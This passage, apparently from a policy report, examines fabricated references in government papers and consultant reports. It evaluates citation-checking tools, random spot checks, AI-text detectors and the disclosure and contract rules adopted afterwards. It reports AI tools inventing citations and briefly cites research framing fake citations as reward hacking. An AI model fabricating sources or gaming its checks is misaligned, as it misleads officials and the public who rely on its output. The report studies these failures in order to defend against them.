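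The larger obstacle was getting the papers. In a separate test, the program found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references, but only 35% of those in biomedicine, often because no free copy existed, so it would probably have left most of the US report's medical citations for people to read. Court cases need other databases. The ABA Journal lists several tools for lawyers, including a Word add-in that looks for invented cases and misquoted passages. Searching the judge's orders for the quoted words would have been enough to check Deloitte's *Amato* quotation.

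The Home Affairs white paper would have failed this step before anyone opened a source, because its text cites nothing from its reference list. A reviewer should send such a document back for that reason alone.

### How accurate the tools are

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free programs on 104 references they had verified by hand. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran a larger test of general AI models, the commercial checker GPTZero and their own program. In both tests, the bad references included real works with wrong details and works that do not exist.

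| Test | Tool | Bad references missed | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badalova and Mayr: 33 bad, 71 real | RefChecker | 3% | 51% |
| | CheckIfExist | 6% | 48% |
| | Hallucinator | 12% | 39% |
| | HalRef | 27% | 75% |
| | HalluCiteChecker | 45% | 28% |
| Shi and colleagues: 467 bad, 2,889 real | CiteAudit | 5% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 22% | 48% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% |
| | GPTZero | 28% | 47% |

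Each of the five free programs wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Badalova and Mayr blame gaps in the databases, incomplete entries and errors in extracting references from PDF files. Some programs are also built for a particular field. HalluCiteChecker searches three databases that mainly cover computing and related sciences, so it would be of little use for a health report.

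CiteAudit did much better, but its developers ran the test, using references they had collected. Their results also show that testing with artificial bad references can be misleading. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 real references in that kind of test, but it flagged nearly half of the real references collected from actual papers. Shi and colleagues found that some models did not reliably search even when told to. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

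Other published figures are less informative than they look. The program in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 known fakes, but the test contained no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) used an AI agent to check 916 references in 90 minutes. The paper reports that the agent wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the 1,212 references in a separate set of published papers. But the agent could not verify about 100 of them, and the paper lists at most 30 specific problems. The other 70 or so were probably real works, but somebody would still have had to look them up.

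The clearest warning about automated checks comes from İlter, who reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced, then in November corrected the rate of fabrication to 0.14%. The original program had flagged 939 citations but none of the 13 fabricated ones. It often joined a DOI to the text after it in the PDF, then treated the failed lookup as a sign of fabrication. It also extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the fabrications.

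Government drafters can avoid much of this because they have the original document and do not need to extract references from a PDF. They should also keep "not found" separate from "not checked", as İlter recommends, since a database that fails to respond provides no evidence about the reference.

Even an imperfect program can save a lot of work if people check what it flags. At the error rates in the table, CiteAudit would have flagged about 27 of the US report's real references and most or all of the seven bad ones, leaving about 34 entries to look up by hand instead of 522. RefChecker would have flagged more than half the list. Accepting everything the program passes is riskier. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the step that accepted references as real without review had worked on earlier data but failed on new data.

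### What a spot check would have found

A reviewer with little time might check a few references chosen at random. If K of the N references are bad, a random sample of n contains at least one bad reference with probability

1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of possible samples of n references from the whole list, and C(N−K, n) is the number of those samples that contain only good references. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a sample has no bad references, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one.

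For South Africa's AI policy, the first reference drawn at random has a 61/67 chance of being real. If it is, the next has a 60/66 chance, and so on. Multiplying ten such fractions gives about 0.36, so checking ten references had about a 64% chance of finding at least one fictitious entry.

| Document | Known bad references | Chance with 3 checks | Chance with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
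|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Affairs white paper | 102 of 148 | 97% | Over 99.9% | 3 |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 6 of 67 | 25% | 64% | 26 |
| ENISA's threat report | 26 of 492 | 15% | 42% | 53 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord | 15 of 450 | 10% | 29% | 81 |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | 7 of 522 | 4% | 13% | 181 |

Looking up three references would almost certainly have stopped the Home Affairs white paper. In the US report, even checking a hundred would have had only a 78% chance of finding at least one of its seven fabricated citations.

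These figures are rough because the counts are minimums and mix different faults. Any undiscovered bad references would raise the chances of finding one. But Home Affairs' 102 include works that News24 merely failed to trace, and some of ENISA's 26 may be real sources with the wrong address. If only four of the seven US references were to non-existent works, as PolitiFact concluded, ten checks had about a 7% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every bad reference in the sample.

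The sample also has to be random. The first of the four missing studies that NOTUS named is in footnote 370, so someone who started at the beginning could have checked 300 footnotes without reaching any of the four.

A reviewer who knows where fabrications are likely can do better than sampling the whole list at random. Ten random checks among the two dozen or so academic works in South Africa's list would have had about a 98% chance of finding a fictitious one, compared with 64% for ten random checks across the whole list.

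If a spot check turns up one fabricated reference, the reviewer can reject the draft and ask for a full check. But a spot check isn't enough to approve a draft for publication, because a clean sample proves little about the other references. Even if 16 of South Africa's 67 references had been false, ten random checks would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

Before publication, somebody should confirm that every cited work exists and that its details match the citation. At three minutes per work, this would take about three and a half hours for South Africa's list and 26 hours for the US report's. If a long document has too many sources to read them all, the drafters should at least read those behind figures, legal claims and recommendations, and spot-check the rest.

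### Why detectors and declarations are no substitute

The best AI-text detectors are now very good at telling whether a person or a model wrote a passage. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human-written ones. But detectors do not look up references, so a human-written policy could pass with six invented references, and an AI-written policy would fail even if its reference list were perfect.

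Detectors are also less useful for documents that people and AI produced together, as many government drafts now are. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model polish the abstracts of published papers. Two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished abstracts, depending on the detector and the age of the paper, so readers cannot tell from a flag whether AI drafted a text or only edited it. When the researchers ran AI-written versions through software designed to disguise them, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. Some detectors have a "mixed" label for jointly written texts, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms were much more common when that label counted as AI use. In a single trial described in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram rated an article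 as 93% human although the article openly quoted long passages by ChatGPT.

A check before publication could catch errors in references without settling whether AI caused them. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports on Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references. Dignum blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", and the national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

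An AI-use declaration doesn't establish whether the references are real. If ENISA's account is right, its staff could have truthfully declared "minor editorial revisions" and still published 26 faulty footnotes. A drafter who copies an invented reference from someone else's paper can truthfully declare that they used no AI. Other drafters will use AI and not declare it. Retraction Watch links to a study of 5,000 journals and 5 million papers which found that AI policies had failed to reduce undisclosed use. A specific declaration is still useful. If a drafter declares that a chatbot supplied or formatted the citations, the checker knows to look up every one by hand.

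## Rules and checks governments adopted for their own staff

Of these public bodies, only ENISA is known to have responded to its own false references with a written rule that people must check references. Two South African departments announced new controls within weeks, but neither appears to have published the text by early December 2026. Several other measures address similar subjects, but they came before the scandals or have no known connection with them.

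| Measure | Date | Kind | Status by December 2026 | Response to a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø's AI policy | September 2024 | Disclosure, checking | Adopted in writing | No, earlier |
| US order on "gold standard" science | 23 May 2025 | Research standards | Adopted in writing | No, earlier |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's promise of human verification | November 2025 | Checking | Announced | Yes |
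| ENISA's policy on footnotes and AI use | 2026 | Checking, disclosure | Adopted in writing | Apparently |
| Mandatory AI course at Australia's Department of Home Affairs | March 2026 | Training | Adopted in writing | No known link |
| AI checks and declarations at South Africa's Home Affairs | 30 April 2026 | Checking, disclosure | Announced | Yes |
| "AI verification" in South African departments with DA ministers | 30 April 2026 | Checking | Announced | Yes |
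| South African communications department's framework for AI use | May 2026 | Disclosure, checking | Announced, perhaps adopted internally | Yes |
| Guidance with South Africa's National School of Government | May 2026 | Training | Announced | Yes |

### Home Affairs and the DA's ministers

On 30 April 2026 the Department of Home Affairs promised to "design and implement AI checks and declarations" as part of its internal approvals. It set no deadline and did not explain what an AI check was. The phrase could mean looking up the sources, which would have exposed the white paper's false references within minutes, or running a document through an AI-text detector, which would have been little use against them.

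If somebody attached the reference list after Cabinet's decision, even a proper check before approval would have missed it. To prevent this, the department would have to check the final file just before publication and allow no additions afterwards. It has not announced who would do this, or whether the drafter or a more senior official would sign the declaration.

The same day, *DA National Executive Members to implement AI document verifications* (Schreiber, 2026) announced that the party's ministers would make their departments "urgently implement AI verification as part of the policy document approval process". Schreiber wrote as the DA's coordinator in the national executive, so this was a commitment by one party's ministers, not a government regulation. It would still have covered both South African cases, because DA ministers ran both departments. But "AI verification" is as vague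 as "AI checks", and departments under ministers from other parties were not obliged to adopt it.

Schreiber also promised to raise the matter at the next Cabinet meeting so that the whole government would adopt the same approach. A rule for papers going to Cabinet would have been the most useful of the South African proposals, since Cabinet had approved both policies, but it is unclear whether Cabinet agreed to such a rule. SAnews reported that in June the government left "national standards on the ethical use of AI" to the reworked AI policy, but ministers could require a reference check for their own papers without waiting for that policy.

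### The communications department's framework

In his May budget speech, *Communications and Digital Technologies Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, Malatsi told MPs that his department would be "enforcing an internal responsible AI use policy" and would review how it develops policy. It is unclear whether the internal policy existed yet, because two reports of the committee hearing on 26 May disagree. Mzekandaba reported the director-general, Jordan-Dyani, as saying that the department was already enforcing its framework, which had "been taken through its governance structures". Moonstone reported her as saying that the department had begun developing one.

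Both reports paraphrase her. The department may have approved a first version and kept working on it, or she may have described a draft still going through approval as if it were already in force. Without a published text, it is impossible to examine the wording or confirm that staff have to follow it.

The department outlined the framework. According to Moonstone, it would formalise what the department expected of staff on disclosure, validation and accountability whenever they used AI in official work. Malatsi also wanted "internal guardrails" for undeclared AI use, as ITWeb reported, and Jordan-Dyani wanted to move beyond self-disclosure.

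Moonstone reports that Jordan-Dyani wanted stronger verification and authentication "where AI tools are used". But if staff hide their use of AI, nobody will know to apply the extra verification. A rule to check every reference in every document avoids this problem.

A declaration of AI use might not have stopped the draft AI policy. The two suspended officials have admitted only to editing with ChatGPT, and a reviewer who read that in a declaration could reasonably have skipped the reference list. On a better form, staff would state whether AI had found, added or reformatted any source, and name the person who had since opened each one.

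Jordan-Dyani said the current disciplinary cases fell under general public service rules and labour law. A written duty to declare AI use would make future cases easier, but neither the communications department nor Home Affairs has announced a specific penalty.

Since the withdrawal, the communications department is known to have arranged only one reference check. It asked the expert panel to do this check, which covers a single policy.

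### Training in South Africa

The communications department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other institutions could use. Jordan-Dyani hoped for a shared understanding of when officials may use AI, what they must check and who is responsible for the result. No such guidance appears to have been published by early December.

The school already had other digital training under way. The South African Government (2026) announced a week-long programme on digital transformation for executives, run with a Russian state academy from 13 April, 12 days before News24 reported the false references. The programme came from an agreement signed in November 2025. Masiteng, in *National School of Government, Microsoft sign agreement on skills development*, describes a much larger plan to teach 100,000 government employees about AI, cybersecurity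 and digital literacy. Training that broad could cover invented sources, but the agreement is no evidence that it does.

In late August the Department of Public Service and Administration launched a chatbot that gives public servants access to circulars, legislation and policy updates in nine official languages, according to SAnews' *AI chatbot brings Batho Principles to the future* (2026). The minister responsible, Mzamo Buthelezi, said it would cut the time officials spend searching for information. The chatbot may well help a drafter find a real circular, but the drafter still has to open it before citing it.

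### ENISA's check on footnotes

ENISA's policy is the most specific of the measures that followed a case. It requires human checks of footnotes and an acknowledgement of AI use. ENISA adopted it in 2026, the same year the German press reported the faulty footnotes in its threat report.

Someone who opened the links in all 492 footnotes of ENISA's main annual publication would probably have found most of the 26 faulty ones, whether or not AI had caused them. At a minute each, that would take about eight hours. But the check has to come after any final edit with an AI tool, since ENISA blames such a tool for altering the links.

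Despite the requirement to acknowledge AI use, ENISA has not added a disclosure to the opening pages or methodology of the corrected report. It may apply the policy only to new publications, but it could easily have added a sentence to this one.

### Tromsø and Alaska

Tromsø municipality adopted a policy against trusting unreviewed AI text five months before it published its proposal to close schools. If staff had followed the policy, the seven invented sources should not have reached the public unmarked.

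The policy did not help because everyone had a general duty to be careful, but no particular person had to answer the colleague who asked whether AI had generated the sources. A rule naming one person to check the source list, with authority to hold the document back, would have had a much better chance of working.

Someone other than the person who compiled a reference list should check it, which in a small office may mean asking a colleague from another unit. By that standard, Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, could not have checked the citations she had used AI to add.

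Alaska also has the only disclosure in this section that is visibly in use, in its education department's later guidelines on AI for schools. That disclosure doesn't establish that staff must disclose AI use in every document or that anyone must check the sources. It is also unclear whether Tromsø tightened its policy after PwC's inquiry.

### "Gold standard" science in the United States

President Trump's order on "gold standard" science sets standards for science in federal agencies, such as reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review. He signed it six days before NOTUS revealed that the "Make America Healthy Again" report cited studies that did not exist, so the order cannot have been a response to that discovery. The invented citations failed the order's reproducibility standard because nobody can reproduce a nonexistent study.

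The February order that created the commission had made much the same demand, but it did not prevent the fabricated citations. Both orders describe good research. To catch the citation in footnote 370, the commission needed a more basic instruction to open the journal issue and look for the article.

After the errors were exposed, officials corrected that one report but introduced new errors. A rule for staff would have to cover corrections too, because a replacement source needs the same check as the original. It is unclear whether the health department has since adopted such a rule.

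### General AI rules in Australia

The false references in Australia came from Deloitte, so the government's most direct response concerned suppliers. It also expanded guidance and training for its own staff, but there is no evidence that Deloitte's report prompted this.

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets rules for the government's use of technology, issued new guidance on public AI tools like ChatGPT. According to *Not sensitive?*, by the law firm Mallesons, it replaced cautious interim guidance with a risk-based approach and explicitly allowed staff to use these tools with information classed as "OFFICIAL", but not anything more sensitive. The guidance probably dates from 2025, since Mallesons describes a government security advisory from that year as recent. It made AI easier for officials to use, which would be an unusual response to a scandal about AI. The change Mallesons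 describes is mainly about what staff may type into a chatbot, rather than the copying of its output that puts fabricated references into documents.

The agency also provides an introductory AI course for all staff through the APS Academy, the public service's training academy. The academy says the course teaches staff how AI works, when generative AI is suitable and how to apply their own judgement. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has made what is probably the same course compulsory. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, a page that tracks changes in agencies' public statements about AI, records this commitment from a March 2026 statement.

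The new statement does not appear to have been a reaction to Deloitte's errors, which had become public seven months before. The department had first published such a statement in February 2025, and the tracker links the new one to government-wide plans for AI. The original is the safer source for the exact terms, because an AI model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the tracker's summary of the changes. The department also promised that no AI system would make decisions affecting individuals without human review. That promise protects visa applicants, for example, but does not cover reference lists.

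The training would have done little to prevent the Deloitte case, because the employment department's officials had not misused a chatbot. They needed an instruction to look up the cited works before accepting the report, which a course on using AI responsibly might not teach.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

After the errors in the Education Accord, Newfoundland and Labrador's education department promised human verification but did not explain who would do it. Like the South African plans, the promise is about AI use, so it would not cover a false source that a person had copied from elsewhere. The province's first concrete changes concerned suppliers.

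## Rules governments adopted for consultants and suppliers

A government can search its own staff's drafts and chat histories to find the source of a false reference, but when it buys a report, it usually sees only the finished text. The supplier keeps the working files, and the government may not be able to demand them unless the contract gives it that right. Governments also hire consultants for subjects their officials don't know well, so the officials may miss a doubtful claim. The contract largely determines whether the supplier has to disclose its use of AI and whether the government gets money back for poor work.

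After Deloitte's errors, Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract terms and Australia promised to change its. Most of the new terms are about disclosing AI use, and they do much less to ensure that anyone looks up the sources.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's tender wording

The province updated its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the false citations in Deloitte's health staffing plan became public. It revised its tender templates and submission forms on 15 January 2026. The procurement forms page of the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador does not include these templates, but The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the main passages. Under the new wording:

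- Bidders must declare "all intended or potential uses/applications of AI" in the work and outline them.
- The province may assess AI-related risks at any time before or after it awards the contract, using any tools it considers necessary.
- The supplier must restrict or disable AI functions in what it delivers if the province asks.
- Whatever the supplier delivers is subject to the province's own AI policy.

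Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, told The Canadian Press that the province could also approve, deny or modify a supplier's use of AI, and audit it. He called these "big changes" but added that "we're learning as we go".

The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, dated 17 April 2025, covers consultants and suppliers as well as employees. They may use only AI technology that the government has approved. They must check its output for accuracy before using it and note that they used AI.

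The province therefore had a written rule against unchecked AI output six weeks before it released Deloitte's plan and four months before it released the Education Accord. If someone in government used AI to add the accord's false sources, that person probably broke the rule. The rule would have been harder to enforce against Deloitte, because its 2023 contract did not mention AI. The new wording makes the policy part of the contract.

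### Applying the wording to the health staffing plan

If the tender for the plan had included this wording, Deloitte would have filled in the form in 2023, two years before the plan came out. It could have answered "No" in good faith if it had no plans to use a chatbot. Because the form also covers "potential" uses, a cautious bidder would more likely have written that AI might support research and drafting, which would have been true but would have told the province almost nothing. The passages The Independent quotes do not require suppliers to update the form when their plans change.

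If Deloitte had declared AI use, the province could have asked it to name the tools and refused some of them. Under the AI policy, the Office of the Chief Information Officer assesses AI technologies for privacy, fairness and human oversight, among other things, before departments may use them, but a chatbot that passes this assessment can still cite articles that don't exist.

The province could have made further checks during the work, for instance by running a draft's reference list through a citation checker. It had little need for a special clause to do this, since officials were always free to look up the works cited in a report they had paid for. A right to see Deloitte's prompts and chat histories would have been more useful. Petten's mention of audits suggests that the province may have such a right, but the quoted wording does not mention records. The power to disable AI functions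 makes sense for software with a built-in chatbot, but it would not have helped here because a 526-page report has no such functions.

If the duty to validate AI output had applied when Deloitte delivered the plan, Deloitte would clearly have breached it. Deloitte has admitted that AI supported a small number of citations, and nobody can have validated a reference to an article that does not exist. But the duty covers only information that AI generated, not false references copied from elsewhere.

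The wording is weakest on sanctions. The only one the policy states is "disciplinary action", which suits an employee better than a company, and none of the quoted passages covers repayment. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Public Procurement Policy* (2026) has a stronger sanction, which lets the head of a public body suspend a supplier from bidding for that body's work if the supplier fails to meet the terms of even one contract with it. The supplier can appeal to the chief procurement officer and then to a court. The power to suspend comes from older regulations, but the new AI terms give officials a more specific breach to cite. The province does not appear to have used this power against Deloitte.

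### Who has to use it

The same procurement policy does not include a question about AI in its list of what public bodies must put in a tender document. In August 2026 the Town of Clarenville invited bids for a study of walking and cycling routes (*Consultant Services*, 2026). The town's submission form requires consultants to declare conflicts of interest and contact with competitors, but not AI use.

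The province is still ahead of most others in Canada. In March 2026 The Canadian Press found that Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no AI provisions in their procurement documents. Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick had some for information technology. Alberta expected companies to be able to explain how they used AI and to keep careful records in case of an audit. Those records would probably be more useful than a declaration for finding out how a false reference got into a report.

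Two reviews in Newfoundland and Labrador could still lead to further rules. For one, Premier Tony Wakeham assigned a minister, Mike Goosney, to work on guidelines. By March, Goosney's department had not answered The Independent's request for an update. For the other, the Office of the Chief Information Officer was reviewing how the government uses AI. The government does not appear to have published results from either review.

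### Australia's contract terms

Australia had model contract clauses on AI before anyone found the errors in Deloitte's report. The Digital Transformation Agency published version 2.0 on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the clauses are optional and that agencies can use them when a supplier uses AI to provide a service, as well as when they buy an AI system.

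The government promised more in November 2025, when the public service minister, Katy Gallagher, presented a plan for AI in the public service. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* gives the deadlines, and Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes the terms. Two of them apply to "panels" (lists of pre-approved suppliers) and to ClauseBank, a collection of ready-made contract terms.

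| Measure | Date | What the supplier must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model clauses, version 2.0 | March 2025 | Get the buyer's approval to use AI | Published, optional |
| Rule for the management consulting and "People" panels | Due by end of 2025 | Disclose planned AI use when quoting for work | Announced |
| New clauses for ClauseBank and the government's standard contracts | Due in early 2026 | Take full responsibility for the work, with or without AI, and be transparent about AI use | Apparently not yet published |

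As the government has described them, the two new measures require disclosure of AI use but not consent to it. Neither includes a specific duty to check sources or repay fees. "Full responsibility" would stop a consultant from blaming the software, but the term does not specify what the consultant owes the government for a false reference.

The rule for the panels may have taken effect on time, since officials told senators in early December 2025 that they had informed large consulting firms of it. The new clauses seem to be late, since *Protecting your data when consultants use AI* (Wilson, 2026) still described the ClauseBank requirements as "forthcoming" in May. The law firm Lander & Rogers expects agencies to start asking other suppliers about AI, so the practice may spread without a formal rule.

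The Digital Transformation Agency also planned to publish a model contract and guidance on AI procurement by the end of 2025. It listed both as help for agencies buying AI tools, so they are less relevant to an ordinary consultant's report.

### Applying the Australian terms to Deloitte's review

The employment department hired Deloitte through the management consulting panel, so the new disclosure rule would have covered the review. Under that rule, Deloitte might have mentioned in its 2024 quote that it hoped to use AI to analyse the system's code. Even without it, Deloitte sent the department a proposal that set out the tools, risks and safeguards, according to the letter that the Department of Finance released. The department assessed the proposal before it agreed.

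This was much more thorough than the new rule requires, but it did not prevent the errors. The errors arose when Deloitte's staff used other AI tools on the citations just before delivery. Probably nobody had planned this when preparing the quote.

The optional model clauses would have been more useful, because they would have made it a breach of contract to use AI on the citations without the department's approval. The two sides could have added them when they amended their agreement on 10 June 2025, less than a month before the final report. But approval alone would not have ensured that anyone looked up the cited books.

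The panel's existing terms let Deloitte play down the problem. The finance ministry was considering whether the errors were a "Significant Event" under the panel agreement. Deloitte replied in a letter that they were not, because they could not have a material adverse impact on any matter listed in the relevant clause. In the same letter, it admitted that AI had produced false citations in a review of whether a penalty system followed the law. A clause that named fabricated references as a breach would make such an argument harder.

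### What Deloitte says about its own controls

Deloitte has said little publicly about what it has changed. Its letter to the finance ministry mainly described controls it already had. The firm said everyone on the team had taken training on responsible AI use, including the technology's limits and the importance of checking all output against source materials. That training did not prevent the errors, so more of it is unlikely to be enough.

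BABL AI's *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote* reports second-hand that Deloitte was tightening its quality assurance and reconsidering its guidance on AI in client work. In Canada, Deloitte has said it reviewed and corrected the plan's citations, but it has not said how it would prevent new errors. A client would need to know who now opens the cited works, and whether they do so after the last AI edit.

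### Whether stricter clauses are worth it

A stricter clause could require the supplier to confirm that a person has opened every cited work, and to give a link or page number for each. It could also reduce the supplier's fee if any references are fabricated. The clause would apply whether AI or a person had invented them, so the government would not have to prove that anyone had used a chatbot.

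Disclosure alone may soon become a formality. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should assume that consultants use AI. If every bidder declares it, the declaration no longer helps officials decide which reports to check. Wilson writes that some consultants disclose their AI use clearly, some vaguely and some not at all. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* recommends that agencies require notification in all their contracts but consider how detailed the notices should be. The UK Government's *PPN 017* suggests that buyers ask whether a supplier used AI to write its bid, which reveals even less about how the supplier will write the report.

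This is a good objection to relying on a form that bidders fill in before the work starts. A description of how the supplier used AI, submitted with the finished work, would be more informative, especially if it covered the citations. The objection doesn't apply to a duty to check sources, which is useful even if every supplier uses AI.

Suppliers may pass on the cost of checking citations, but it is small. Deloitte's final report for Australia had roughly 140 footnote entries. Looking them up at three minutes each would take about seven hours, which at A$400 an hour would add A$2,800, or 0.6% of the fee. Spending 15 minutes on each to read the relevant passage would cost A$14,000, or about 3% of the fee, which is a seventh of what Deloitte had to repay. Cooper also argued that AI saves consultants time and money, so governments should expect better reports, with more interviews and clearer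 methods. Some of the saved time could go into checking sources.

A more serious objection is that a special clause is unnecessary because suppliers already have a duty to do competent work. Australia's employment department did not need a clause on fabricated references to get its refund, which supports this view, but the refund covered only the last payment.

By contrast, Newfoundland and Labrador does not appear to have recovered anything. Brake reports that the province's accounting regulator can restrict or suspend a firm's licence, but it had no power over Deloitte's separate consulting company. A government that wants accountants' professional standards to apply has to write them into the contract or hire a company that is bound by them.

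Jim Dinn, the NDP leader, asked whether the province should do such work itself instead of paying large consulting firms. Officials would then have access to the drafts, but the false sources in the Education Accord may have been added inside the government.

The loss from a breach of a general duty is also hard to calculate. Deloitte's forecasting model may be sound, and nobody has shown that the province made a worse decision because of the four false citations. If the contract had set a fee reduction in advance, the province would not have to work out how much the citations cost it.
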